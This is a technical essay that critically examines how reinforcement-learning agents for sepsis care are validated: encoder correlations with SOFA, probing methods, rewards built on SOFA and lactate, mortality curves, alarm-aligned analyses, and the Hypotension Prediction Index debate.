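Dead-end Discovery estimates risk from a state made up of 64 numbers that summarize a patient's history. If the state carries no information about failing kidneys, the risk estimate can't respond to them. So one way to check an agent is to test whether its state contains a standard severity score, without considering values or treatments.

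In the usual test, the encoder turns a patient's record up to some time step into a vector with coordinates z₁, z₂ and so on. The researcher computes SOFA, SAPS II and OASIS for the same time step, then the Pearson correlation between each coordinate and each score over many patients. A correlation of 1 or −1 means one quantity is a straight-line function of the other, and 0 means they have no straight-line relationship.

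### Seven encoders

Killian, Zhang and colleagues (2020) ran this test on seven kinds of encoder in *An Empirical Study of Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*. They used MIMIC-III records of 19,418 patients with sepsis, just over 9% of whom died within 48 hours of their last observation. Each record covers up to 72 hours in four-hour steps, with 33 measurements per step. Like the encoder in Dead-end Discovery, the encoders learned by predicting the next step's measurements. Six of them carry a memory from step to step, while the plain autoencoder uses only the current step.

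Killian and colleagues then trained the encoders again with an extra term in the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

Loss = prediction error − λ₁ρ(SOFA) − λ₂ρ(SAPS II) − λ₃ρ(OASIS)

Here ρ is the correlation between the state and a score, and each λ is a weight. An encoder can now lower its loss by making its coordinates rise and fall with the scores. Killian and colleagues kept the three weights equal but varied their size from 0.25 to 100 across encoders to limit the damage to prediction.

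The table gives results on test patients. The prediction error is each encoder's lowest in any setting. Guessing the average for every measurement would give an error of about 1. The last column is for encoders that also received age, gender, weight, ventilation status and readmission status.

| Encoder | Prediction error | Correlation with SOFA, no extra term | Correlation with SOFA / SAPS II / OASIS, extra term |
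|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.480 | 0.00 | 0.65 / 0.50 / 0.66 |
| Recurrent network | 0.466 | 0.01 | 0.65 / 0.51 / 0.66 |
| Approximate information state | 0.468 | −0.01 | 0.65 / 0.52 / 0.65 |
| Decoupled dynamics module | 0.465 | −0.01 | 0.63 / 0.52 / 0.67 |
| Deep signature transform | 0.586 | −0.01 | 0.57 / 0.47 / 0.60 |
| ODE-RNN | 0.470 | 0.00 | 0.63 / 0.50 / 0.65 |
| Neural CDE | 0.489 | 0.01 | 0.52 / 0.38 / 0.54 |

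Every encoder's average correlation with each of the three scores was within 0.01 of zero without the extra term and substantial with it. Adding the background features raised the SAPS II correlations by 0.07 to 0.12 and left the SOFA ones almost unchanged. Killian and colleagues took this as a sign that severity scores are entangled with demographics, but the SAPS II increase has a simpler explanation, since age is one of the items in that score.

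The term raised the correlations, but prediction got slightly worse for most encoders and clearly worse for two, and every encoder reached its lowest error without it. With the term, survivors and non-survivors separated better in two-dimensional plots of the states for most encoders. But when Killian and colleagues trained treatment policies on the states and scored them by importance sampling, the term gave no demonstrated advantage.

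The neural CDE produced the best policies by a wide margin, even though it had the second-highest prediction error and, with the term, the lowest correlation with all three scores. Someone choosing an encoder by either measure would not have picked it.

### What an average correlation can miss

Encoders without the term probably do encode information correlated with the scores, although Killian and colleagues concluded that they don't. The 33 measurements include one for each of SOFA's six organ systems. The encoders predicted about half of the variation in the next step's measurements, which they could hardly have done without keeping information about the current ones.

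The measure itself is a more likely culprit. Suppose that SOFA is exactly the scaled sum of 64 independent coordinates, each with the same variance σ²:

SOFA = c(z₁ + z₂ + … + z₆₄)

The covariance of any one coordinate with SOFA is cσ². Variances of independent quantities add up, so SOFA's standard deviation is c × √64 × σ, or 8cσ. The correlation is therefore

cσ² / (σ × 8cσ) = 1/8 = 0.125.

Each coordinate accounts for less than 2% of the variation in SOFA, but the 64 together determine it completely. If half of them entered the sum with a minus sign, that half would have correlations of −0.125 with SOFA, and the average over all 64 would be zero. The published averages use signed correlations, so positive and negative values may have cancelled.

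The same arithmetic makes the high correlations less impressive. If the 64 coordinates were uncorrelated with each other, their average correlation with any score could be at most 0.125. An average of 0.65 requires an average correlation of at least 0.41 between pairs of coordinates. So the extra term rewards an encoder for storing the same information many times, which leaves less room for other information. That would explain the worse predictions, and it fits Killian and colleagues' observation that the term compressed the states of some encoders.

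The agent can also use SOFA about as easily when it is spread across all the coordinates as when it sits in one. The first layer of the network that estimates values takes weighted sums of the coordinates, so it can recover a spread-out score.

### Was the training unstable?

Gao (2025), in *Stable CDE Autoencoders with Acuity Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, offers a different explanation for the null result. A neural CDE (controlled differential equation) updates its state continuously as measurements arrive, and a numerical solver approximates these updates. If the learned equation changes too sharply for the solver, numerical errors build up and training can fail. The model's error then rises on both training patients and other patients, whereas in ordinary overfitting it rises only on other patients. Gao argues that Killian and colleagues missed the problem because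 they trained for a fixed number of rounds.

Gao used the same patients and the same kind of loss, with a correlation weight of 1. A checkpoint (a saved copy of the encoder) counted as stable if its error on validation patients was close to the lowest so far, its total loss had stayed within 2% of the minimum for 30 rounds, and its average correlation with the scores on training patients was at least 0.7.

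Policies built on the stable checkpoint had an estimated return of 0.9195, where survival counts as 1 and death as −1. If the estimate is accurate and outcomes are not discounted, that return implies 4% mortality, compared with 9.2% in the data. Policies built on an overtrained checkpoint had an estimated return of 0.00000032. In a group where 91% survived, a weighted average of outcomes should almost never be that close to zero. Gao calls this a complete failure of value estimation, and it does look more like a failed estimate than a policy under which half the patients die.

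Both of those checkpoints used the correlation term, so the comparison tests stability and leaves the term untested. Gao's other encoders help to separate the two:

| Neural CDE encoder | Correlation term | Stable by Gao's rule | Policy return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped early | Yes | Yes | 0.9195 |
| Overtrained | Yes | No | about 0 |
| Implicit solver | Yes | Yes | 0.9206 |
| Penalty on stiff equations | Yes | Yes | 0.9189 |
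| Clipped gradients | Yes | Yes | 0.6547 |
| No correlation term | No | Yes | 0.6381 |

Only the last row removes the term. The drop from 0.92 to 0.64 is the best evidence in the paper that the term helps, but it comes from a single comparison in an appendix, and the stopping rule makes it harder to interpret. The rule requires a high correlation with the scores, and an encoder without the term would probably have almost none. Gao tuned the stopping settings separately for the two encoders, so the encoders may differ in more than the term.

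The encoder with clipped gradients is a problem for Gao's account. It included the term, trained stably, and grouped patients with similar scores together, yet its policy did about as badly as the one without the term. Gao suggests that clipping suppresses large updates that carry clinical information, such as information about sudden deteriorations. If so, a state can match the severity scores well and still be a poor basis for choosing treatment.

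There are also reasons to doubt that instability explains the result from 2020:

- The null result covered all seven encoders, and most of them have no differential equation to solve.
- The CDE of 2020 didn't show the collapse that Gao describes. With the term, its average correlation with SOFA was above 0.5, whereas Gao's overtrained encoder was near zero.
- Gao gives a return of about 0.775 for earlier work. Gao's own stable encoder without the term did worse than that, which is odd if instability was what had held the earlier one back.

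On Gao's side, the CDE's prediction error in 2020 varied more between training runs than any other encoder's, so some instability is plausible.

The size of the returns is also uncertain. Gao tried 18,432 combinations of settings, picked the one with the highest estimated return on the validation patients, and then reported returns on validation patients. The best of many noisy estimates is usually too high. Gao also acknowledges that importance sampling is very sensitive here to the threshold for counting a treatment as plausible.

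Prediction error and the correlation loss had a correlation of 0.96 across training rounds. Gao's last argument is that they must therefore reflect the same underlying quality. But training was pushing both down at once, and any two quantities that fall together and then rise sharply together will correlate strongly, whatever they measure.

### Probes and their controls

A linear probe avoids the trouble with averages. The researcher freezes the encoder and fits a regression that predicts SOFA from all the coordinates at once:

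predicted SOFA = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

Researchers fit the probe's weights on one set of patients and measure its accuracy on another. In the example with 64 coordinates, the probe recovers SOFA perfectly. A probe can also be a small neural network, which would find scores that the state encodes nonlinearly.

A flexible probe can learn the answer by itself instead of reading it from the learned state. Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) addresses this problem in language models by pairing the real task, such as naming a word's part of speech, with a control task in which each word has a random label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than neural-network probes of similar accuracy. According to the survey *Understanding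 AI from the Inside* (2026), one can't tell whether a probe with low selectivity relied on the property in question or on spurious features.

SOFA is a number, so its control has to be numerical. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the true values among the examples, trains the probe on the shuffled data ten times, and reports

error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task / error on the control task).

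If a probe's SOFA predictions were off by 1.2 points on average, and by 3.0 points after shuffling, the error reduction would be 0.6.

Plain shuffling is too weak a control for hospital data, because a probe could do better than chance just by detecting how long the patient has been ill. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in language models, where some positions in a chain of reasoning have higher success rates than others. It shuffles labels only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes still beat this control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other. The equivalent control for hospital data would shuffle SOFA scores only among patients at the same number of hours from sepsis onset.

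Control tasks assume that the state doesn't help a probe learn random labels, but it does if it identifies the word being labeled. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74% on randomly assigned parts of speech, only 20 points below its score on the real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test had indicated the opposite. A patient's state might similarly identify the patient, since successive four-hour steps look much alike. Putting all of a patient's steps in either the training set or the test set prevents a probe from exploiting this.

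For SOFA, the most important comparison is with an untrained encoder. The measurements determine most of the score, so even random weights that combine 33 measurements into 64 numbers would preserve much of it. A probe on the learned state is evidence that training made organ failure easier to read only if it outperforms both a probe on the untrained encoder's state and a probe on the raw measurements.

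A concept-based test starts from examples of a condition instead of a score. The researcher encodes time steps with and without kidney failure, for example, and fits a linear classifier to tell them apart. The classifier's weights define a direction in the state space that represents kidney failure. The researcher then moves patients' states slightly along that direction and records how the agent's output changes. Repeating this with directions fitted to randomly chosen groups shows how large a change arises by chance.

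In health records, the comparison group is hard to choose. Patients with kidney failure also tend to be older and sicker in other ways, so a poorly matched group gives a direction that represents being old and very ill rather than having kidney failure. Matching on age, hours since onset and the other organ scores helps, but it leaves fewer patients. Shifting a state along the direction may also produce a state unlike any real patient's, in which case the agent's output means little.

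Neither a probe nor a correlation establishes that the agent uses what its state contains.

### When SOFA is already part of the training

SOFA is rarely an independent standard for these agents. It can be calculated from the inputs, and it may also be an input itself, a training target, or part of the reward. Each of these uses builds in some agreement between SOFA and the learned state before anyone tests for it.

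The most influential reward of this kind comes from Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. Their agent also has SOFA and lactate among its inputs. Survival in intensive care earns 15 and death −15, and each earlier step earns

r = −0.025 × [SOFA unchanged and above 0] − 0.125 × (change in SOFA) − 2 × tanh(change in lactate).

The bracket is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The function tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so lactate can add or subtract at most 2 per step. Sukovic and Radanovic (2024), in *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, reuse the reward with the same constants. (Their printed formula multiplies the change in SOFA by −2 instead of −0.125, presumably a misprint.)

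This reward depends mostly on lactate. A rise of 1 mmol/L lowers the reward by 2 × tanh(1), or 1.52, about as much as a 12-point rise in SOFA. A patient whose SOFA score stays at 18 receives the same penalty, 0.025 per step, as one whose score stays at 2, although Raghu and colleagues describe the reward as penalizing high SOFA scores as well as increases.

Because the reward depends on changes, it builds in less agreement than one might expect, and partly in the wrong direction. Without discounting, the SOFA changes over a stay add up to the final score minus the current one, so they contribute

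0.125 × (current SOFA − expected final SOFA)

to a state's value. For a given risk of death and a given expected final score, a *higher* current SOFA means a higher value, because the patient has more improvement ahead. The effect is small here. Eight extra points of SOFA are worth 1 point of reward, the same as a 3-percentage-point reduction in the risk of death.

The effect is larger for lactate. If a patient's lactate falls from 10 to 2 mmol/L by 1 per step, the agent receives about 12 points. The earlier rise from 2 to 10, if it happened within one step, subtracted only 2 points because of the cap. The net reward is therefore about 10 points, equivalent to a 34-percentage-point reduction in the risk of death. If the agent gives a high value to a patient with very high lactate, that value may reflect the expected reward for clearing it, so it isn't evidence that the agent has failed to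 learn that high lactate is dangerous.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A value-based deep reinforcement learning model with human expertise*, leave SOFA out of the inputs but use it in the reward and the learning rule. The reward is 0.6 times the fall in SOFA at each step, with 24 for survival and −24 for death. Eight extra points of current SOFA are therefore worth 4.8 here, equivalent to a 10-percentage-point difference in mortality. When SOFA is below 5, the agent learns the value of continuing with the doctors' treatments, and from 5 upwards it learns the value of continuing with its own. A jump in value at a SOFA of 5 could therefore come from this rule alone.

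Wang and colleagues' simulated patients use a reward based on the level of the SOFA score, so low values at high SOFA are built in. But their version of SOFA leaves out clotting and scores circulation entirely by vasopressor dose, and the state's six measurements don't include mean arterial pressure. An agent trained on these patients could therefore match this SOFA perfectly without receiving a blood pressure reading.

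SOFA can also enter through the choice of reward. *medR* uses language models to write many candidate rewards, then selects among them partly by how well the total reward over a stay correlates with a score that adds survival to the share of time SOFA stayed near its admission level. A correlation between total reward and a stable SOFA is therefore a result of the selection.

| Where SOFA enters | Example | Agreement that is built in | Agreement that is still informative |
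|---|---|---|---|
| Calculable from the inputs | Killian and colleagues, no extra term | A probe finds much of SOFA in the state | A better probe result than with an untrained encoder |
| An input itself | AI Clinician | The state reflects SOFA | Low values at high SOFA, since only survival earns reward |
| A training target | Gao | The state correlates with all three scores | A link with lactate, which none of the scores includes |
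| Reward for changes in the score | Raghu and colleagues; Wu and colleagues | Higher values when SOFA is about to fall | Low values at high current SOFA |
| Reward for the level of the score | Wang and colleagues | Low values at high SOFA | A link with lactate, which the reward leaves out |

Lactate is an input to most of these agents, so we would also expect to find it in the state. A harder test is to probe the state for the SOFA score a day later, which nobody can calculate from the current measurements. The baseline would be a forecast from the current SOFA score and the raw measurements. If the state predicted the later score better than this baseline, it would contain some information about where the patient is heading. Killian and colleagues list whether their own encoders capture this as an open question.

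## Whether risk estimates and alarms follow the patient's deterioration

A state can contain a patient's SOFA score without the risk estimate depending on it, because the value network may give that part of the state no weight. So researchers also test the output. Some plot deaths against the estimated value. Others align patients' records at the time of an alarm and examine what happened before and after it. The results of both methods tend to look encouraging, but neither method compares the agent's output with what a nurse could already read from the chart.

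### Mortality plotted against value

In the simplest test, the researcher computes the agent's Q value for the treatment the patient actually received at each recorded time step, sorts these values into bins, and calculates the share of patients in each bin who died. If the agent has learned anything about danger, mortality should fall as the Q value rises.

It usually does. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, trained an agent much like the AI Clinician on 21,189 stays from MIMIC-III. It had 200 patient groups, 30 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, and a reward of 1 for discharge and −1 for death. They divided its Q values into twenty bins, and mortality fell steadily from the lowest values to the highest. Xu, Perera and colleagues (2025), in *medDreamer*, built an agent that learns a simulator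 of patients and trains partly on simulated courses. Among 21,233 patients with sepsis, its expected return and observed mortality had a clearer negative relationship than the same plot for a policy that imitated clinicians. They report the same for ventilated patients in a second database. (Their sepsis reward includes changes in SOFA and lactate, so the expected return is not purely a forecast of survival.)

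A third version uses a cost instead of a value. In *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, Fang, Liu and Gong (2024) wanted an agent to learn which situations and treatments to avoid without hand-written rules. They used doctors' records as examples of acceptable care. As examples of unacceptable care, they used treatment courses from a generative model that was given an unrealistically high reward as its target. A second network learned to assign low costs to the real courses and high costs to the generated ones. On validation patients, mortality rose with the cost. When they removed the layer that weighs different moments in a patient's history, the cost no longer rose in step with mortality.

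They also plotted the cost against four clinical measurements. It rose with SOFA and with lactate. For blood pressure and heart rate, it was lower inside the normal range (70 to 100 mmHg and 60 to 100 beats per minute) than outside it. Plots are a useful addition to correlations because a straight-line correlation can be close to zero when danger lies at both ends of a scale, even if the agent has learned the pattern perfectly.

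A falling mortality curve is evidence that the agent ranks patients correctly, but it can look more impressive than it is. If mortality across ten equal groups rose in even steps from 5.5% in the safest to 14.5% in the most endangered, the curve would fall steadily. But if the value couldn't separate patients within a group, its AUROC would be only 0.59, and SOFA does much better. Binning hides the overlap between patients who live and patients who die, and that overlap makes prediction hard.

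Liu and colleagues' data contain 335,703 time steps from 21,189 stays, or about 16 per stay, and all the steps from one stay share one outcome. An error band computed as if the steps were independent will be much too narrow.

Calibration is a stricter requirement than ranking because the risk implied by each Q value must match the observed mortality. With rewards of 1 for survival and −1 for death and no discounting, a Q value of 0.6 implies 20% mortality. But most treatment agents estimate Q values assuming the best possible care from the next step onwards, so if doctors ever make avoidable mistakes, observed mortality should be higher than the implied risk. A gap of ten percentage points could therefore mean that the agent is too optimistic or that better care would have saved one patient in ten, and the calibration curve would look the same in both cases.

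### What the curve leaves out

At each time step, the plot uses only the Q value of the treatment the doctor chose, not the values of the other 24 or 29 treatments. Replacing those other values with random numbers after training would make the agent's recommendations nonsense but leave the mortality curve unchanged.

Liu and colleagues' agent is a real example of this gap. They used its Q values to score several policies, including one that never gives a vasopressor and never gives more than 100 mL of fluid in four hours. This policy scored about as well as the doctors' own, with no significant difference. That is hard to believe in a population that includes patients in septic shock, and Liu and colleagues conclude that confounding by indication biases such agents against intervention. Yet mortality fell smoothly across the whole range as the same Q values rose.

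Fang and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from their own curve. They reason that higher mortality is often due to poor medical decisions, so a cost that rises with mortality must reflect the quality of those decisions. But a cost that measured only how ill patients were would produce the same curve, because very ill patients die more often even when their doctors do everything right. The conclusion is also odd because they trained the network to treat the doctors' records as the standard of good care.

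Xu and colleagues go a step further and use the curve to predict how many patients their policy would save. They compute the average expected return of the treatments it recommends, find that return on the curve, and read off the mortality. This gives 14.25% for sepsis, compared with about 23% under the doctors. (The 95% interval they print starts at 14.6%, so it excludes their own estimate.)

The method assumes that a higher return implies the same drop in mortality whatever raised the return. But along the curve, returns are higher mainly because the patients are healthier. Suppose mortality is 20% among patients with a return of 10 and 10% among patients with a return of 15. If the agent overestimates the value of a rarely used treatment by 5 points and recommends it to everyone in the first group, their expected return rises to 15 and the method estimates that the policy would halve their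 mortality, even though nothing about the patients has changed.

MBRL-GMM, one of the rival agents in the comparison, performed so badly on other measures that Xu and colleagues say it had not learned a meaningful model of patients. Its estimated mortality from the curve was still 17.53%, well below that of the doctors.

### Patients aligned at the first alarm

A mortality curve combines all the time steps, so it can't show whether the estimate changed as a patient got worse. To check this for their Dead-end Discovery system, Fatemi and colleagues lined patients up at the first red or yellow flag and averaged their measurements, treatments and values from 24 hours before the flag to 16 hours after it.

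This left 77 survivors and 74 non-survivors. Before the flag, the two groups had similar SOFA scores and similar values. About 4 to 8 hours before it, blood pressure, SOFA and other measurements clearly worsened, and so did the values. After the flag, both groups' values recovered slightly, then the non-survivors' values fell sharply while the survivors continued to improve. Fatemi and colleagues infer that the flag marks a critical point, at which a patient either begins to recover or enters a dead-end, and that better treatments were available at the time.

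The averages support the modest claim that the agent's risk estimate moves in the right direction when a patient's measurements worsen. This is expected, because those measurements are among the agent's inputs. The larger claims depend on how the analysis selected and sorted its patients.

The analysis includes only patients who went 24 hours without a flag and then stayed at least another 16 hours. They make up only about 3% of the survivors in the test set and 26% of the non-survivors. This leaves out everyone who was flagged soon after arrival and everyone who died within 16 hours of the flag. The second exclusion matters more, because a warning would have come too late for those patients, and omitting them makes the time between the flag and death look longer than it would be on a ward.

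Aligning patients by when they were flagged produces part of the pattern. Time zero is when a patient's value crosses the threshold, so the average value has to be low there and higher beforehand, even if the values were drifting at random. Values also tend to recover partially after a random dip, as these did after the flag. The recovery may reflect a change of treatment, as Fatemi and colleagues suggest, but noise would produce the same pattern.

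Sorting patients by their final outcome produces another part of the split. Patients who die generally get worse first, and patients who leave intensive care generally get better, so any measurement related to illness will eventually diverge between the two groups, as SOFA did. A useful control would repeat the analysis with a simple alarm, such as a two-point rise in SOFA, set to go off as often as the flag. If the curves split in the same way around that alarm, we can learn little about the flag from the split.

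Fatemi and colleagues say the similarity between survivors and non-survivors before the flag rules out the argument that they were different kinds of patients to begin with. But two groups can have the same average SOFA of 8 when everyone in one group scores 8 and the other is split evenly between 4 and 12. Even patients with identical scores can differ in ways that the agent's inputs don't capture, and Fatemi and colleagues list illnesses from before admission among the features they would like to add. The agent's own values were also similar for the two groups up to the flag, and gave no better indication than SOFA of which patients would die.

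According to the paper's introduction, the values capture deterioration 4 to 8 hours before clinical interventions. But in its description of the aligned curves, the turning point coincides with a sharp increase in fluids and vasopressors, and both come 4 to 8 hours before the flag. So on average, doctors had already stepped up treatment when the system raised its first flag. Each step lasts four hours, so the lead or lag is only one or two steps.

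In a similar case, the agent's value estimate for one patient dropped suddenly between the fifth and sixth steps and never recovered. A nurse's note from the sixth step records that the patient had become hypotensive after intubation, that staff had started vasopressin, and that lactate was rising. It also mentions a possible move to comfort care. The estimate correctly reflected the patient's deterioration, but the bedside staff had recognized it too.

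The inference about better treatments depends on the gap between the value of the treatment given and the fifth-best value among the 25 available. Such a gap appears even when all treatments are equally good. If the network's estimates differed only by independent random errors, the fifth-highest of 25 would still be about 0.9 standard deviations above the average, and the highest almost 2. Doctors' choices don't depend on the network's errors, so the estimated values of the treatments they chose would usually fall near the average. The gap also appeared for survivors, as one would expect if it came from noise or if treatment could have been better for everyone.

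Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the system on patients from another hospital or have clinicians review the treatments it advised against. Either check could change the findings. A flag may partly reflect one hospital's habits, such as how quickly its staff order a lactate test or start a vasopressor, in which case it would go off at different times in other hospitals.

### What the estimate adds to the marker

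The checks so far test whether the agent's risk estimates rise and fall with the severity of illness. SOFA does this too, and any hospital can calculate it. An alarm is worth installing only if it gives doctors information that SOFA doesn't, so it must disagree with SOFA some of the time.

Take 200 invented patients. Half have a high SOFA score, and 30 of them die. The other half have a low score, and 5 of them die. Alarm A goes off for every patient with a high score. Alarm B goes off for only 45 patients, some from each half:

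| Group | Patients | Deaths | Alarm A: patients flagged (deaths) | Alarm B: patients flagged (deaths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High SOFA | 100 | 30 | 100 (30) | 38 (24) |
| Low SOFA | 100 | 5 | 0 (0) | 7 (3) |
| Total | 200 | 35 | 100 (30) | 45 (27) |

Alarm A matches SOFA for all 200 patients and alarm B for 131, so a check that rewarded agreement with clinical knowledge would score A higher. But A produces 70 false alarms and B only 18. A patient has a 30% chance of dying when A goes off and a 60% chance when B does.

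B catches three fewer deaths than A, because it misses six that A catches and catches three that A misses. It also avoids 52 false alarms. A is therefore the better choice only if catching one more death is worth more than about 17 false alarms, which could be true if the response to an alarm is a quick look at the patient but is unlikely if the response is a large dose of fluid.

The table also shows that B's advantage comes from separating patients within each SOFA group. Among patients with a high SOFA score, 63% of those B flags die, against 10% of those it does not flag. In the low group, the figures are 43% and 2%. Alarm A treats all patients within a group alike. An overall AUROC or mortality curve would count the difference between the groups in A's favor, although the doctors already had that information.

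Published comparisons with SOFA rarely go this far. Fatemi and colleagues argue that SOFA cannot identify dead-ends because most of the patients already had a high score. They also point out that the agent's values fell more sharply than SOFA and varied less between patients. But the sharper fall may only reflect a different scale, and varying less between patients doesn't necessarily make the values more accurate.

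Alongside their agent, Liu and colleagues trained a conventional model to predict death from the same patient data. This "mortality index" outperformed SOFA, with an AUROC of 0.85. At its most balanced threshold, it correctly classified 73.1% of the readings from patients who died and 80.0% of those from patients who survived. About a third of its warnings were correct, while the other figures imply that roughly 12% of all readings came from patients who died.

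This is a good result for the index, but the index is a supervised model whose changes supplied extra rewards in one version of the agent. The comparison does not cover the agent's own Q values. SOFA was also an easy baseline to beat. Two of the index's four most important inputs, the coma scale and bilirubin, are SOFA items, and the other two are lactate and blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function. A simple regression on those four numbers might beat SOFA as well. A fair baseline for an agent is the best simple model that uses the same measurements, which SOFA was not designed to be.

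### The Hypotension Prediction Index

Alarm A closely resembles the Hypotension Prediction Index, which Edwards Lifesciences sells as part of a bedside monitor. The index is a supervised model, not a reinforcement learning agent. It uses the shape of the arterial pressure wave to score, from 0 to 100, the risk that MAP will soon fall below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. The monitor sounds an alarm at 85. In the original validation, the index predicted hypotension five minutes ahead with an AUROC of 0.95.

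Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022), in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, noticed that the published curve looked too good, because at some threshold the index caught more than 60% of hypotensive episodes with practically no false alarms. They traced this to how the developers chose their examples. A reading counted as a "hypotension" example if an episode followed 5, 10 or 15 minutes later, whatever the pressure at the time. A "no hypotension" example had to come from the middle of a 30-minute stretch in which MAP stayed above 75.

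So every MAP reading below 75 in the data came before an episode. If 60 of 100 "hypotension" readings were below 75, an alarm set to sound below 75 would catch 60% of episodes with no false alarms, without any analysis of the pressure wave. On a real patient, it would often give false alarms, because MAP frequently dips to 72 and comes back up. Enevoldsen and Vistisen compare this to removing everyone under 60 from the healthy group in a study and then finding that youth predicts disease perfectly.

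The developers also trained the model on data selected in the same way, which is a worse problem than a test that overstates performance. They had screened more than 2.6 million combined features to choose the final 23, but below 75 mmHg no other feature could improve on MAP alone. In *The hypotension prediction index is not a validated predictor of hypotension*, Vistisen and Enevoldsen (2024) argue that this may have forced the index to learn almost exclusively from MAP. They propose measuring the index's added value by subtracting the performance of the current MAP reading from that of the index. Only one of the eight later validation studies they had found in 2022 had made that comparison, and it favoured the index, with an AUROC of 0.926 against 0.807 for MAP.

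Davies, Sessler and colleagues (2024) replied in *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches*. Five of the fourteen authors work for Edwards Lifesciences, and most of the others have received fees from it. They reanalysed about 4.15 million readings from 2,022 patients, mostly during surgery. This time they started from every usable reading outside a hypotensive episode and looked forward for hypotension. The index had an AUROC of 0.923 five minutes ahead, and they conclude that it is highly useful for predicting hypotension. But current MAP scored 0.932 on the same data and was also slightly better at 10 and 15 minutes, so by the critics' measure the index's added value was zero or slightly negative.

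How closely the index appears to follow MAP depends on the statistic used. Davies and colleagues found that MAP accounted for 77% of the variation in the index. The review *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* cites a study of 100 surgical patients with a rank correlation of 0.99, and calls the pattern a "mirror effect". These figures are compatible because the index is limited to values from 0 to 100, which makes its relationship with MAP curved. A rank correlation can capture a curved relationship that a straight-line fit would partly miss.

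Two further studies compared the alarms themselves. *Hypotension prediction index is equally effective* (2024) found that 31.9% of index alarms were correct, against 32.9% for an alarm that goes off when MAP falls to 72 mmHg. Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025), in *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, followed 91 surgical patients with 448 hypotensive episodes:

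| Alarm | Average warning, minutes | Alarms followed by hypotension | Episodes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index at 85 or above | 2.39 | 30.6% | 1.1% |
| Index at 85 or above for 40 seconds | 2.59 | 55.6% | 1.1% |
| MAP below 72 | 2.23 | 27.3% | 0.8% |
| MAP below 75 | 3.52 | 20.5% | 3.0% |

The 40-second version, which brings up a message on the monitor, appears more accurate than the MAP alarms because it waits to see whether the reading persists, which any monitor could do. When Rellum and colleagues applied the same 40-second rule to the MAP alarms, the differences largely disappeared.

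Monard, Ferlay and colleagues (2026), in *Hypotension prediction index to predict hemodynamic instability related to renal replacement therapy*, recorded 1,243 hours of data from 40 intensive care patients on continuous dialysis. They counted an event when MAP fell below 65, when staff started a vasopressor or raised its dose substantially, or when the patient showed other signs of not tolerating fluid removal. The hypotension prediction index had an AUROC of 0.89 and a sensitivity of 99.7%. But it was close to useless as a warning, because when an alarm was correct, the patient's MAP already averaged 63.4, below the limit, and the event followed an average of 103 seconds later.

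The high scores came mostly from episodes that were already under way. The monitor produces a reading every 20 seconds, so one long spell of low pressure counts as dozens of alarms, each followed by a correctly predicted event. When Monard and colleagues counted only alarms and events that came after a quiet hour, the number of alarms fell from 65,801 to 147. Of those, 33 came before an event, and about four in five new events had no new alarm before them.

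The best evidence for the index comes from trials in which staff used it. The meta-analysis *Predictive ability of hypotension prediction index and machine learning methods* (2024) pooled nine studies with 364 patients in each group. Hypotension, measured by depth and duration together, was a little over half a standard deviation lower in patients whose care followed the index. That is a real benefit, but the other group received each hospital's standard care, so we can't tell from these studies whether the benefit came from this index in particular or would come from any early alarm.

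A trial can separate them only if the control group also gets an early alarm. *Comparison of a mean arterial pressure alarm to the hypotension prediction index* (Mulder, Florax and colleagues) describes the design of a blinded randomised trial that does this. *Haemodynamics during surgery* (Florax, 2024) reports from a randomised comparison of the two that a mean arterial pressure alarm with a raised threshold could effectively replace the index.

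The Hypotension Prediction Index would have scored almost perfectly on a check for agreement with medical knowledge, because it rises whenever blood pressure falls. A correlation with SOFA close to 1 should likewise count against a claim that the sepsis agents offer new insight. A low correlation isn't evidence of insight either, because random numbers would also correlate poorly with SOFA. Only the patients' outcomes can show whether a disagreement is useful or an error.

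### Stratified, within-patient and lead-time analyses

Three analyses would address most of these problems, and researchers could run all of them on data they already have.

The first is to draw the mortality curve separately for patients with similar marker readings. Xu and colleagues already divide their patients into those with a SOFA of 5 or less, 6 to 14, and 15 or more, but they use the groups to compare drug doses and plot value against mortality for everyone together. If the curve still falls within each band, the value contains something that SOFA lacks. Narrow bands are better, since a patient with a score of 14 is much sicker than one with a score of 6. A regression avoids the bands altogether:

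log-odds of death = β₀ + β₁ × SOFA + β₂ × MAP + β₃ × lactate + β₄ × V

The researcher fits this model with and without the last term and compares the two versions on patients from another hospital. If V improves the prediction there, it contains information that the three markers don't. MAP needs at least a curved term, since both very low and very high pressures can be dangerous.

Even a value that passes this test might never change during a patient's stay. An agent that estimated risk from age alone would add information to SOFA and produce a reasonable mortality curve, but its estimate for any one patient would stay flat while their blood pressure collapsed. Within-patient analysis removes stable differences between people by looking only at changes. For each patient, the researcher compares the change in value over one step, V(t) − V(t−1), with the change in SOFA or lactate over the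 same step and then over the *next* one. A link with the same step means that the estimate follows the patient's condition, while a link with the next step, after accounting for the current readings, means that it predicts the next change.

Fatemi and colleagues provide some simpler within-patient evidence. Only 0.5% of survivors stayed on a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 32.6% of non-survivors. A persistent flag is therefore a stronger warning sign than an intermittent one, much as with the 40-second rule for blood pressure, but waiting eight hours to confirm it uses up much of the warning time.

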